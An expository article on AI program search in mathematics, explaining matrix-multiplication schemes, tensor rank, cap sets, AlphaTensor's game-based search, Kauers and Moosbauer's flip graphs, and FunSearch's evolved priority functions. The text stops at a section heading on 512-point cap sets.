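# AI program search on long-open problems in mathematics and algorithms: AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

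## The two problems and why progress on them had slowed

Program search is the automated search over computer programs or algorithms. One piece of software proposes candidates, another runs and scores them, and the better ones are used to generate the next round. Google DeepMind built the best-known systems, AlphaTensor (2022), FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). AlphaTensor is a forerunner, since it searches directly for ways to multiply matrices and doesn't write programs. The systems drew attention because they improved mathematical records that had stood for years, in one case for half a century.

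Two problems have received much of the attention. The first is to find the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two matrices. The second is to find the most points one can pick from a certain finite grid without any three lying on a line.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry of the product C = AB combines a row of A with a column of B. For 2-by-2 matrices, for example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, for a total of eight. The same method takes n³ multiplications for n-by-n matrices.

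In 1968 Volker Strassen set out to prove that no method uses fewer multiplications. Expecting a hard proof, he started with the 2-by-2 case, as *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016) recounts, and there he found a method with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his products in this form:

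- m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the answer:

- c₁₁ = m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆
- c₁₂ = m₁ + m₂
- c₂₁ = m₃ + m₆
- c₂₂ = m₅ + m₇ + m₁ − m₃

The second line is the easiest to check. Expanding m₁ + m₂ gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct value of c₁₂.

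The scheme uses one fewer multiplication than the ordinary method but 18 additions instead of four. This doesn't help when the matrix entries are single numbers, but the entries can also be matrices themselves, called blocks. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 blocks the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while adding them takes a million additions. At that size, avoiding one block multiplication saves far more work than the 14 extra block additions add.

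Two 4-by-4 matrices can each be divided into four 2-by-2 blocks. Strassen's formulas then require seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49, compared with 64 by the ordinary method. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, repeating the division ten times reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. In general, if n = 2ᵏ, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals n raised to the power log₂ 7, about 2.807. The extra additions change the constant factor but not the exponent.

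All of this depends on the order of factors. Numbers commute, meaning that xy = yx, but matrices in general do not, so a scheme that swaps two factors anywhere fails as soon as its entries are blocks. Strassen's never does: an a-factor always stands to the left of a b-factor. The restriction has a real price. Also in 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂,

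which holds for numbers. The term x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A and y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so one can compute each of them once and use it many times. For 4-by-4 matrices that makes 32 products for the entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, 48 in all. One fewer than Strassen, then, but only for numbers: the identity needs y₂x₂ = x₂y₂, and the scheme cannot recurse. The 48-multiplication scheme that AlphaEvolve found in 2025 can.

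### A scheme as a sum of simple tensors

Computer searches for such schemes work on a different description of the same thing. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in that research group's list of open problems, states it compactly. A scheme with r multiplications is a way of writing

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ,

where each L is a weighted sum of entries of A, each R is a weighted sum of entries of B, and each P is a fixed matrix recording where in the answer the product goes. For Strassen's m₁, L picks out a₁₁, R is b₁₂ − b₂₂, and P has a 1 in both places of its right-hand column, because m₁ enters c₁₂ and c₂₂.

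A tensor, here just a three-dimensional array of numbers, can represent the whole problem. For 2-by-2 matrices, the three sides of the array list the four entries of A, of B and of C. A cell holds a 1 if its entry of A times its entry of B is a term in its entry of C, and a 0 otherwise, so the array has 64 cells and eight 1s. A rank-one tensor works like a multiplication table made from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, in which each cell holds the product of one number from each list. Every multiplication in a scheme corresponds to one rank-one tensor. The ordinary method splits the array into eight such pieces, each with a single 1. Strassen's seven pieces have nonzero entries in cells where the array has 0s, but these cancel when one adds the pieces up.

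Finding a fast scheme therefore means writing one particular array as a sum of as few rank-one arrays as possible. The smallest possible number is the array's rank. A proposed answer is easy to check by adding up the rank-one arrays and comparing the sum with the original array, even for 4-by-4 matrices, where the array has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. Finding an answer is much harder. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* quotes the DeepMind researcher Alhussein Fawzi as saying that even the 3-by-3 case has more possible algorithms than the universe has atoms.

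Winograd proved that seven multiplications is the minimum for 2-by-2 matrices. The minimum is still unknown for every larger square size, as *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form* (2025) points out. The best known 3-by-3 scheme uses 23 multiplications, and a theorem of Markus Bläser shows that at least 19 are needed. For 4-by-4 matrices, the same theorem gives a minimum of at least 34, and before AlphaTensor the best known scheme was still to apply Strassen's twice, which takes 49.

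### Rank and exponent

The other measure of progress is the exponent, ω. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which ω is the infimum of the numbers a for which n-by-n multiplication takes at most on the order of n^(a+ε) arithmetic operations, for every ε > 0. ω is at most 3, because the ordinary method takes on the order of n³ operations, and at least 2, because an algorithm has to write down n² entries.

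If a scheme multiplies k-by-k matrices using r multiplications, applying it recursively shows that ω is at most the logarithm of r to the base k. Strassen's 2-by-2 scheme uses seven multiplications, which gives a bound of 2.807. A 4-by-4 scheme with 48 gives about 2.7925, so saving one multiplication at that size lowers the bound by roughly 0.015.

News coverage of AI results has often confused rank with exponent. Bläser's bound shows that any 4-by-4 scheme needs at least 34 multiplications, and even 34 would give an exponent of only about 2.54. The record for ω has been below that since 1981, through a different kind of construction. The laser method, which is behind the records from the late 1980s to mid-2026, starts from a fixed tensor that is not itself a matrix product but takes few multiplications to compute for its size. The method multiplies this tensor by itself many times, then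 extracts many separate matrix products that together need fewer multiplications than expected. The saving appears only in the limit. Quanta Magazine describes the resulting algorithms as of purely theoretical interest, since they beat Strassen's only for absurdly large matrices. The search for small schemes and the search for a better ω are therefore nearly separate fields, and success in one is little evidence of progress in the other.

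### Cap sets

The points of the grid in the cap set problem are the 3ⁿ vectors of length n whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a set of these points in which no three distinct points sum to the zero vector. Three points sum to zero exactly when, in every coordinate, their entries are all equal or all different. Three distinct points like this form a line, if lines that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge. The card game SET is the case n = 4. Its 81 cards are the points, and a cap set is a layout with no valid "set".

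The two-dimensional grid has nine points. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, because their coordinates are all 0 or 1, and three such numbers sum to zero modulo 3 only if they are equal. Adding (2,2) breaks this, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. No cap set in this grid has five points. Suppose one did. Each of the grid's three rows can hold at most two of the five points, so one row holds a single point, P, and the other two rows hold two each. Four lines run through P. One is its row, which contains none of the other four points, so those four lie on the remaining three lines, and one of these lines must hold two of them. Those two points and P make a full line, which a cap set cannot contain.

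Arguments like this soon become long. Mathematicians know the largest size up to dimension 6:

| Dimension n | Points in the grid | Largest cap set | n-th root of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 2.0801 |
| 4 | 81 | 20 | 2.1147 |
| 5 | 243 | 45 | 2.1411 |
| 6 | 729 | 112 | 2.1955 |

In dimension 8 the best construction before FunSearch had 496 of the 6,561 points, and nobody knew whether that was the maximum.

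The last column matters because two cap sets can be combined into a larger one in a higher dimension, as Tyrrell (2022) proves in a few lines in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*. If A is a cap set in dimension n and B is a cap set in dimension m, their product consists of every vector formed by a point of A followed by a point of B. If three vectors in the product sum to zero, so do their A-parts and their B-parts. Since A and B are cap sets, the three A-parts must be the same point, and so must the three B-parts, which makes the three vectors identical. The product is therefore a cap set with |A| × |B| points in dimension n + m. Repeating this with the 112-point cap set in dimension 6 gives cap sets with 112² points in dimension 12 and 112³ in dimension 18, so the maximum size grows at least like 2.1955ⁿ.

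The growth constant is the limit, as n increases, of the n-th root of the size of the largest cap set in dimension n. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, notes that the product rule ensures this limit exists and equals the supremum of these roots over all dimensions. A single finite cap set in any dimension therefore proves a lower bound on the constant. Similarly, a single finite scheme for matrix multiplication proves an upper bound on ω.

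A plain product of two cap sets never has a higher growth constant than the better of the two, so going beyond 2.1955 required a different construction. Yves Edel, building on work by Calderbank and Fishburn, took unions of several different products. He used three cap sets in dimension 6, one with 12 points and two with 112, chosen so that they do not interfere with one another. Each product is defined by a code word, which specifies which set goes into each block of six coordinates. Suppose there are ten blocks and ten code words, each placing the small set in a different block and large sets in the other nine. The union has 10 × 12 × 112⁹ = 120 × 112⁹ points in dimension 60. A plain product of ten large sets has 112 × 112⁹, so the union is slightly larger, and the growth constant rises to about 2.198. Longer and better lists of code words, which Tyrrell calls admissible sets, raise it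 further. Edel reached 2.2174 in 2004 and Tyrrell 2.2180 in 2022.

An upper bound must hold for every possible cap set, so a construction cannot prove one. For decades the best results showed only that a cap set is smaller than 3ⁿ by a factor of about n, which left open whether the growth constant was 3. Ellenberg and Gijswijt (2016), in *On large subsets of F_q^n with no three-term arithmetic progression*, settled this in a very short paper by adapting a method that Croot, Lev and Pach had published weeks earlier. Given a cap set A, they take a polynomial P of limited degree that is zero everywhere except possibly at the negatives of points of A. They then build a square table whose entry in row a and column b is P(a + b), where a and b are points of A. Since A is a cap set, a + b is never the negative of a point of A when a and b differ, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. The limited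 degree keeps the rank of the table low, because every term of P(a + b) splits into a part in a and a part in b, and one of the two has at most half the degree. The number of non-zero entries in a diagonal table equals its rank, so this table has few. If A were large, there would be enough such polynomials to find one whose table has more non-zero entries than the rank allows.

The resulting bound is three times the number of monomials in n variables with each exponent at most 2 and total degree at most 2n/3. In dimension 6 this is 504, far above the true value of 112. For large n, the bound grows like 2.7551ⁿ.

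### In what sense the problems had stalled

By 2022, the growth constant was known to lie between 2.2180 and 2.7551, and ω between 2 and 2.3729. Both ranges left room for improvement, but researchers were finding better constructions more slowly.

In Zadeh's table of records, the bound on ω fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, then did not change for twenty years. From 2010 to 2021 it fell four more times, by about 0.0026 in total. The last of these steps, from 2.3728639 to 2.3728596, lowered it by only about 0.000004. All the later improvements came from further analysis of the tensor that Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced by 1990, mostly by taking higher and higher powers of it, which meant solving larger and larger optimisation problems. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had proved that this line of analysis could never get below 2.3725. Many researchers still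 hoped that ω was 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). Later refinements lowered the bound by another thousandth or two, until an OpenAI model produced an algorithm of exponent 9/4 in autumn 2026. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that algorithm.

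Progress on the lower bound for cap sets was also slow. Tyrrell counts two improvements between 1970 and his own, and all three use versions of one construction. His gain over Edel was 0.0006. To get it, he needed a cap set in 56,232 dimensions and a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. He also calculated the limits of the method. With the same six-dimensional ingredients, even having every ideal admissible set would give a bound of no more than 2.2331. Reaching even 2.225 would take code words of length 54, and the best he could find by computer had length 11. He did not expect further computer search for admissible sets to increase the bound significantly. Constructions since then, some of them from program search, have taken it past 2.229.

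Difficulty only partly explains the slow progress. Tyrrell remarks that the upper bound had received significant attention, in contrast to the lower bound, which he improved as a summer intern at Oxford. The 4-by-4 case of matrix multiplication seems to have been neglected too. Manuel Kauers, who searches for multiplication schemes by computer, and his student Jakob Moosbauer had left it alone because they believed that nobody could beat 49, according to Quanta Magazine. A record that stands for fifty years under those conditions is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because it may mean either that hundreds of people tried and failed or that a few gave up and discouraged others from trying.

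### The search loop and the proof assistant

In both problems, a computer can check a candidate quickly and with certainty. To check a 496-point set in dimension 8, it can take each of the 122,760 pairs, work out the one point that would complete a line, and see whether that point is in the set. But there are 2^6561 possible sets, far too many to try. Program search uses a loop instead. A generator proposes a candidate at random, by altering an earlier one, or by asking a language model to write it. An evaluator, which is ordinary code, runs the candidate, rejects it if it breaks the rules, and otherwise returns a score, such as the number of points in the cap set or the number of multiplications in the scheme. A store keeps the candidates that did well, the generator works from those, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. In *FunSearch*, a talk on his collaboration with DeepMind,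 the computer scientist Omar Fawzi (2026) explains that the system's language model supplies meaningful programs and that nobody has to trust it, because verification is fast and does not depend on it.

A proof assistant, by contrast, is software that checks formal proofs; Lean is the best-known example. The author writes out the definitions, the theorem and the whole argument in a precise language, and a small core program accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules of logic. This works for statements that no single object can establish, such as Ellenberg and Gijswijt's upper bound on the size of every cap set, which Dahmen, Hölzl and Lewis formalized in Lean in 2019. It also works for proofs that few people will read in full. After OpenAI published a Lean proof in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4, the auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 592 modules and ran them through two separately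 written checkers (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what its author intended. A search for large cap sets can build on an improvement from 496 points to 500, but Lean gives no score to show how close a failed proof came.

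## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a single-player game

DeepMind published AlphaTensor in *Nature* in October 2022, in the paper *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. The system is based on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. To apply the same approach to matrix multiplication, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for a scheme into a single-player game.

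### The rules

The board starts as the three-dimensional array that represents the multiplication problem. Each move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w, which define a rank-one array, and the game subtracts that array from the board. The game ends when every cell is zero. The subtracted arrays then add up exactly to the starting array, so the moves form a correct scheme with one multiplication per move.

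The player loses one point per move. A player who has not cleared the board within a fixed limit, 125 moves in the main experiments, loses further points equal to an upper bound on the number of moves needed to clear the remaining array. The entries of the three lists are whole numbers from −2 to 2 for ordinary arithmetic, and 0 or 1 for arithmetic modulo 2. This restriction keeps the arithmetic exact but rules out any scheme that needs a coefficient such as ½.

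Strassen's scheme clears the 2-by-2 board, which starts with eight 1s, in seven moves. The game is hard because a move in a short solution can increase the number of nonzero cells. Suppose the player opens with Strassen's product m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), which goes into c₁₂ and c₂₂. Its array has four nonzero cells. One cancels the 1 that stands for a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂, but the other three land on cells that held 0, so the number of nonzero cells on the board rises from eight to ten. A player who clears one cell at a time would never open with this move, and would need eight moves to finish.

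The game also has far more possible moves than Go, where a player chooses among a few hundred. On the 4-by-4 board, a move consists of 48 numbers with five possible values each, which gives 5⁴⁸ combinations, or more than 10³³.

### How AlphaTensor chooses a move

A neural network takes the current board as input and outputs a sample of promising moves and an estimate of how many more moves the game will take. It generates each move piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence.

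A tree search then uses the network to look ahead. Before each real move it runs 200 simulated continuations early in training, and 800 later on. At every board along the way, a continuation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of earlier continuations through that move, p is the move's share of the network's samples, n counts how often the search has tried the move, N counts all tries from that board, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. When a continuation reaches a new board, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update Q for every move on the path. AlphaTensor then plays one of the moves that the search tried most.

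AlphaZero's search uses the average predicted result. In this game only the best attempt matters, because one game short enough to set a record is a success no matter how many others go badly. Fawzi and colleagues therefore made the search use the optimistic end of the range of predicted results.

Finished games become training data. The network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the scores that followed, which makes the next round of searching better. Early in training, however, there are few good games to learn from. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also trained the network on five million synthetic examples, alongside its own games. Taking an array apart is hard, but it is easy to build one with a known solution by choosing random lists and adding up their rank-one arrays.

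AlphaTensor needed its synthetic examples, even though these random boards look little like matrix multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues tested the system on the 4-by-4 case in ordinary arithmetic, where the full version reached 49 multiplications. Without the synthetic examples it reached only 64, the same as the ordinary method. When it learned from the synthetic examples but not from its own games, it reached 60.

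AlphaTensor also benefited from changes of basis. Rewriting the matrices in different coordinates produces a different array with the same rank, and a scheme for the new array can be translated back to the original. AlphaTensor played from about 100,000 randomly chosen versions of each board and needed to succeed on only one. Translating back also produced some schemes that the game would otherwise forbid, with coefficients as low as −4. Without changes of basis, AlphaTensor's 4-by-4 scheme needed 58 multiplications.

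Fawzi and colleagues trained one network on all matrix sizes up to 5. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, this network found an algorithm that uses 47 multiplications, while a network trained only on that size got no lower than 49. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's AI chips, with 1,600 other processes playing the games.

### The results of 2022

The 47-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices modulo 2 attracted the most attention because it was the first improvement on applying Strassen's scheme twice. Applied recursively, it gives an exponent of about 2.778 for matrices modulo 2.

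AlphaTensor's largest gain in ordinary arithmetic was for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one, which it reduced from 80 multiplications to 76. For two 5-by-5 matrices, the previous record was 98. Sedoglavic and Smirnov (2021), in *The tensor rank of 5×5 matrices multiplication is bounded by 98*, had found a way to multiply three rows of the first matrix by the second in 58 multiplications, and the other two rows take 40. AlphaTensor lowered the total to 96 modulo 2 but equalled the record in ordinary arithmetic. Fawzi and colleagues also combined AlphaTensor's small schemes into larger ones, improving more than 70 records for matrix dimensions up to 12.

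Before 2022, the only known way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications was Strassen's scheme applied twice. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 others, and no change of coordinates or reordering turns one into another.

Fawzi and colleagues also added a reward for short running time on a particular chip. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) reports that the resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual software. Strassen's existing scheme could already provide part of that gain. For 8,192-by-8,192 matrices on Google's chip, applying it twice gave a speed-up of 6.6%, compared with 10.3% for AlphaTensor's algorithm.

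The second concerns skew-symmetric matrices, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found schemes for multiplying small ones by a vector. The researchers noticed a pattern in these schemes and proved that it works for every size n. The general scheme uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half the n² that the previous method needed.

### Why a scheme modulo 2 does not carry over

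Arithmetic modulo 2 has only two numbers, 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Replacing odd coefficients with 1 and even ones with 0 turns any scheme with whole-number coefficients into one that works modulo 2. But a scheme that works modulo 2 may not work for ordinary whole numbers, because the sum of its rank-one arrays can differ from the correct array by even numbers. For example, a cell that should hold 0 may hold 2.

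For ordinary numbers, one could try to correct that cell by changing one of its two 1s to −1. But changing the sign of a number in one of the three lists changes the sign of a whole slice of cells, so correcting one cell can make others wrong. Fawzi and colleagues used a SAT solver to prove that no choice of signs makes their 47- or 96-multiplication schemes work for ordinary numbers. Other schemes with the same number of multiplications might still convert. For real numbers, nobody has got below the 48 multiplications of AlphaEvolve's 2025 scheme.

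### Flip graphs

Three days after the *Nature* paper appeared, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz published a 5-by-5 scheme modulo 2 that used 95 multiplications. Their program started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme and removed one multiplication in seconds. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5} is still not the end of the story* (2022), names AlphaTensor's algorithm after the initials of its thirteen authors. It also presents a 47-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices, which they derived independently of AlphaTensor's by starting from the ordinary 64-multiplication method. Quanta Magazine reported that this took a week of computing.

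Their method repeatedly makes small changes to a scheme that already works. Suppose a scheme contains the three products below, where a and x are combinations of entries of the first matrix, b and b′ are combinations of entries of the second, and the arrow points to the place in the answer where the product goes:

- a · b → c
- a · b′ → c′
- x · (b + b′) → c

The first two products share the factor a. A flip replaces them with

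- a · (b + b′) → c
- a · b′ → c′, and subtracted from c

The answer is the same as before, because the second product removes the unwanted ab′ that the new first product adds to c. There are still two products, so the flip itself saves nothing. But the new first product shares the factor b + b′ with x · (b + b′), and both go to c. A single multiplication, (a + x) · (b + b′) → c, can therefore replace them, leaving two products instead of three. Kauers and Moosbauer call this second step a reduction.

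The flip graph is the network of all correct schemes for a given size, linked by flips and reductions. In *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022), Kauers and Moosbauer describe the search as a random walk on this graph. The program starts from the ordinary method, makes random flips, and takes a reduction whenever it finds one. The number of multiplications can go down but never up. The walk uses no neural network and no score to choose between flips.

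The success of these walks is surprising, because Kauers and Moosbauer found nearly 600,000 schemes exactly four steps from the ordinary method in the 3-by-3 case, and none of them allowed a reduction. Yet more than 95% of walks of ten million steps got from 27 multiplications down to 23, the record since 1976. None reached 22. A walk of a hundred million steps takes minutes and uses almost no memory.

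For larger matrices, the program collects a pool of schemes with the same number of multiplications and starts walks from randomly chosen members. When a walk reaches a scheme with one fewer multiplication, that scheme goes into the next pool. The search runs modulo 2 because this leaves fewer possible factors, so two products are more likely to share one.

Kauers and Moosbauer then tried to convert their results to ordinary arithmetic by extending each scheme from modulo 2 to modulo 4, then to modulo 8, and so on. Each extension requires solving only linear equations, and after enough of them the true coefficients can be worked out. None of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications got as far as modulo 4. Some schemes for other sizes did convert, and by the end of 2022 the records compared as follows:

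| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | any | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | any | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | any | 98 | 98 | 97 |

For 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2, random walks starting from the ordinary method got no lower than 97 multiplications, and they reached 95 only when they started from AlphaTensor's scheme. In every other row of the table, walks starting from the ordinary method matched or beat AlphaTensor with less computation.

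### The records now

Later work removed some of the random walk's weaknesses. A scheme in which no two products share a factor allows no flips, so a walk that reaches one is stuck. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a "plus" move, which temporarily increases the number of products by one so the walk can continue. Moosbauer and Michael Poole searched only among schemes with certain symmetries, a much smaller space, and reached 93 multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices and 153 for 6-by-6. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026), Medley, Gokul and colleagues rewrote the search to run on graphics processors. Their program makes over a billion steps per second on one chip and lowered the 7-by-7 record modulo 2 from 248 to 245.

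The table shows the best known schemes for the main small sizes except 4-by-4. The last column shows the exponent each scheme yields when applied recursively.

| Matrices | Multiplications | Arithmetic | Origin | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 by 2×2 | 7 | any | Strassen, 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | any | Laderman, 1976 | 2.8540 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 76 | any | AlphaTensor, 2022 | 2.8212 |
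| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | any | flip graph with symmetry, 2025 | 2.8163 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 153 | any | flip graph with symmetry, 2025 | 2.8075 |
| 7×7 by 7×7 | 245 | modulo 2 | flip graph on graphics processors, 2026 | 2.8271 |

The online catalogue that Alexandre Sedoglavic maintains at the University of Lille lists AlphaTensor's 76 multiplications for this size, and its *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* credits the *Nature* paper. None of the newer schemes in the table has a lower exponent than Strassen's. The 6-by-6 scheme would need 152 multiplications to achieve that, one fewer than it uses.

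The 3-by-3 record of 23 multiplications has stood for fifty years, and there may be little room to improve it. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) reports a recent proof that 23 is the minimum modulo 2. It is therefore also the minimum for schemes with whole-number coefficients, because any such scheme also works modulo 2. With fractions allowed, the minimum lies between 21 and 23.

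### What AlphaTensor revived

The search for small schemes is much more active than it was before 2022, and AlphaTensor deserves part of the credit. The clearest evidence is the 4-by-4 case, where Kauers and Moosbauer's method did not depend on AlphaTensor's scheme, but AlphaTensor's result gave them a reason to look. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that if somebody had told them there was something to find, "we could have done that earlier."

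Kauers and Moosbauer were already searching for new schemes when the *Nature* paper appeared, and they would probably have published the flip graph method without AlphaTensor, though with less attention and perhaps without the 4-by-4 result. The field was already active, and Kauers, Marijn Heule and Martina Seidl had used SAT solvers to find more than 17,000 different 3-by-3 schemes with 23 multiplications.

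Much of the recent work also pursues goals that AlphaTensor's game did not reward. Perminov used flip graphs and numerical optimisation to find 62,029 essentially different 3-by-3 schemes. These all use 23 multiplications, so researchers now compete to reduce the number of additions. *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (2026) traces a rapid series of improvements from 60 additions to 55.

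Specialists were divided about the system from the start. Josh Alman, who then held the record for ω with Virginia Vassilevska Williams, called it "a proof of concept for something that could become a breakthrough". Vassilevska Williams found it "a little overhyped". Kauers pointed out that finding small schemes is a combinatorial problem already suited to computer search, and said the real test would be whether machine learning could discover a qualitatively new algorithmic idea. The formula for skew-symmetric matrices comes closest to such an idea because it holds for every size, though people had to spot the pattern and prove it. The 47-multiplication scheme is an unexplained list of coefficients, and a random walk found another scheme with equally few multiplications.

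## FunSearch: evolving short programs that build cap sets

AlphaTensor's approach was hard to transfer to other problems. Bernardino Romera-Paredes, a member of both the AlphaTensor and the FunSearch teams, said that it was good for "basically nothing else" than multiplying matrices, according to *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024). The DeepMind team first tried reinforcement learning again, searching directly for constructions, but Alhussein Fawzi told Davis that this did not scale to large cases.

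FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", looks for a short program that builds the construction rather than for the construction itself. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) presented the method. Writing out 512 vectors of length 8 takes 4,096 numbers, but a program that generates them fits on a page and people can read it.

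### The skeleton and the priority function

People write most of the program, called the skeleton, by hand, and it stays fixed. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back. It uses a priority function to give every vector a number, then goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest, with ties in dictionary order. It adds each vector unless it would sum to zero with two already in the set. The result is a valid cap set whatever the priorities are, so the search can change the priority function freely.

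FunSearch starts from a function that gives every vector priority 0, so the skeleton considers vectors in dictionary order. In dimension 3, which has 27 vectors, the skeleton adds 000 and 001, rejects 002 because the three sum to zero, and ends with the eight vectors that contain only 0s and 1s. The same thing happens in every dimension, so in dimension 8 the search starts from 2⁸ = 256 points.

Now suppose the priority is 1 for vectors with exactly two non-zero entries and 0 for all others. Twelve vectors move to the front of the queue:

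- The skeleton adds 011, 012, 021, 022, 101, 102, 110 and 120.
- It rejects 201, because 201 + 110 + 022 = 333, which is zero modulo 3. It rejects 202, 210 and 220 for the same kind of reason.
- It then goes through the other fifteen vectors. Fourteen of them complete a line with two vectors already in the set. The exception is 200, which it adds.

That makes nine points, the maximum in dimension 3. The new function describes this cap set poorly. It ranks four unsuitable vectors highly and ranks the vector 200 no higher than the vectors that fail, but the skeleton makes up for both faults. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) think FunSearch is most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where the evolved code can be imprecise because rigorous code checks its output. Jordan Ellenberg, who proved the upper bound on cap sets with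 Gijswijt, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

The skeleton computes all the priorities before it adds the first vector. Ellenberg and colleagues compare this to a chess engine that ranks every possible move before the game and always plays the highest-ranked legal one. Such an engine would play very badly, but the supplement to the *Nature* paper reports that, for cap sets, functions that also took the current set into account did no better.

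### One round of the search

A language model writes the new priority functions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model trained on code, without training it further on their problems. They prioritized speed over quality when choosing the model because the search needs so many samples.

Each prompt contains two earlier functions, numbered in order of score, followed by the first lines of a third for the model to complete. With the two functions from the example above, it would end roughly like this:

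```python
def priority_v0(el, n):
    """Priority of the vector `el` when building a cap set."""
    return 0.0

def priority_v1(el, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v0`."""
    return 1.0 if np.count_nonzero(el) == 2 else 0.0

def priority_v2(el, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

The prompt leaves out the greedy algorithm and the scoring code. The model writes four completions. Each goes to an evaluator, which puts the function into the skeleton and runs it with a limit of 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. Programs that crash, run out of time or produce invalid output are discarded. Each remaining program's score is the number of points in its cap set. About 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators work in parallel.

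The store of successful programs has to stay varied. If one family of similar functions takes over, every prompt shows the model similar examples, and the search gets stuck. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, called islands. It takes both functions in a prompt from the same island and adds the new function to that island. Every four hours, it wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

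Within an island, the system groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks group i with probability

exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a "temperature". The lower T is, the more the choice concentrates on the best groups. T falls from 0.1 towards zero while the island gains 30,000 programs, then returns to 0.1 and starts falling again. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to go into the prompt.

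### 512 points in dimension 8

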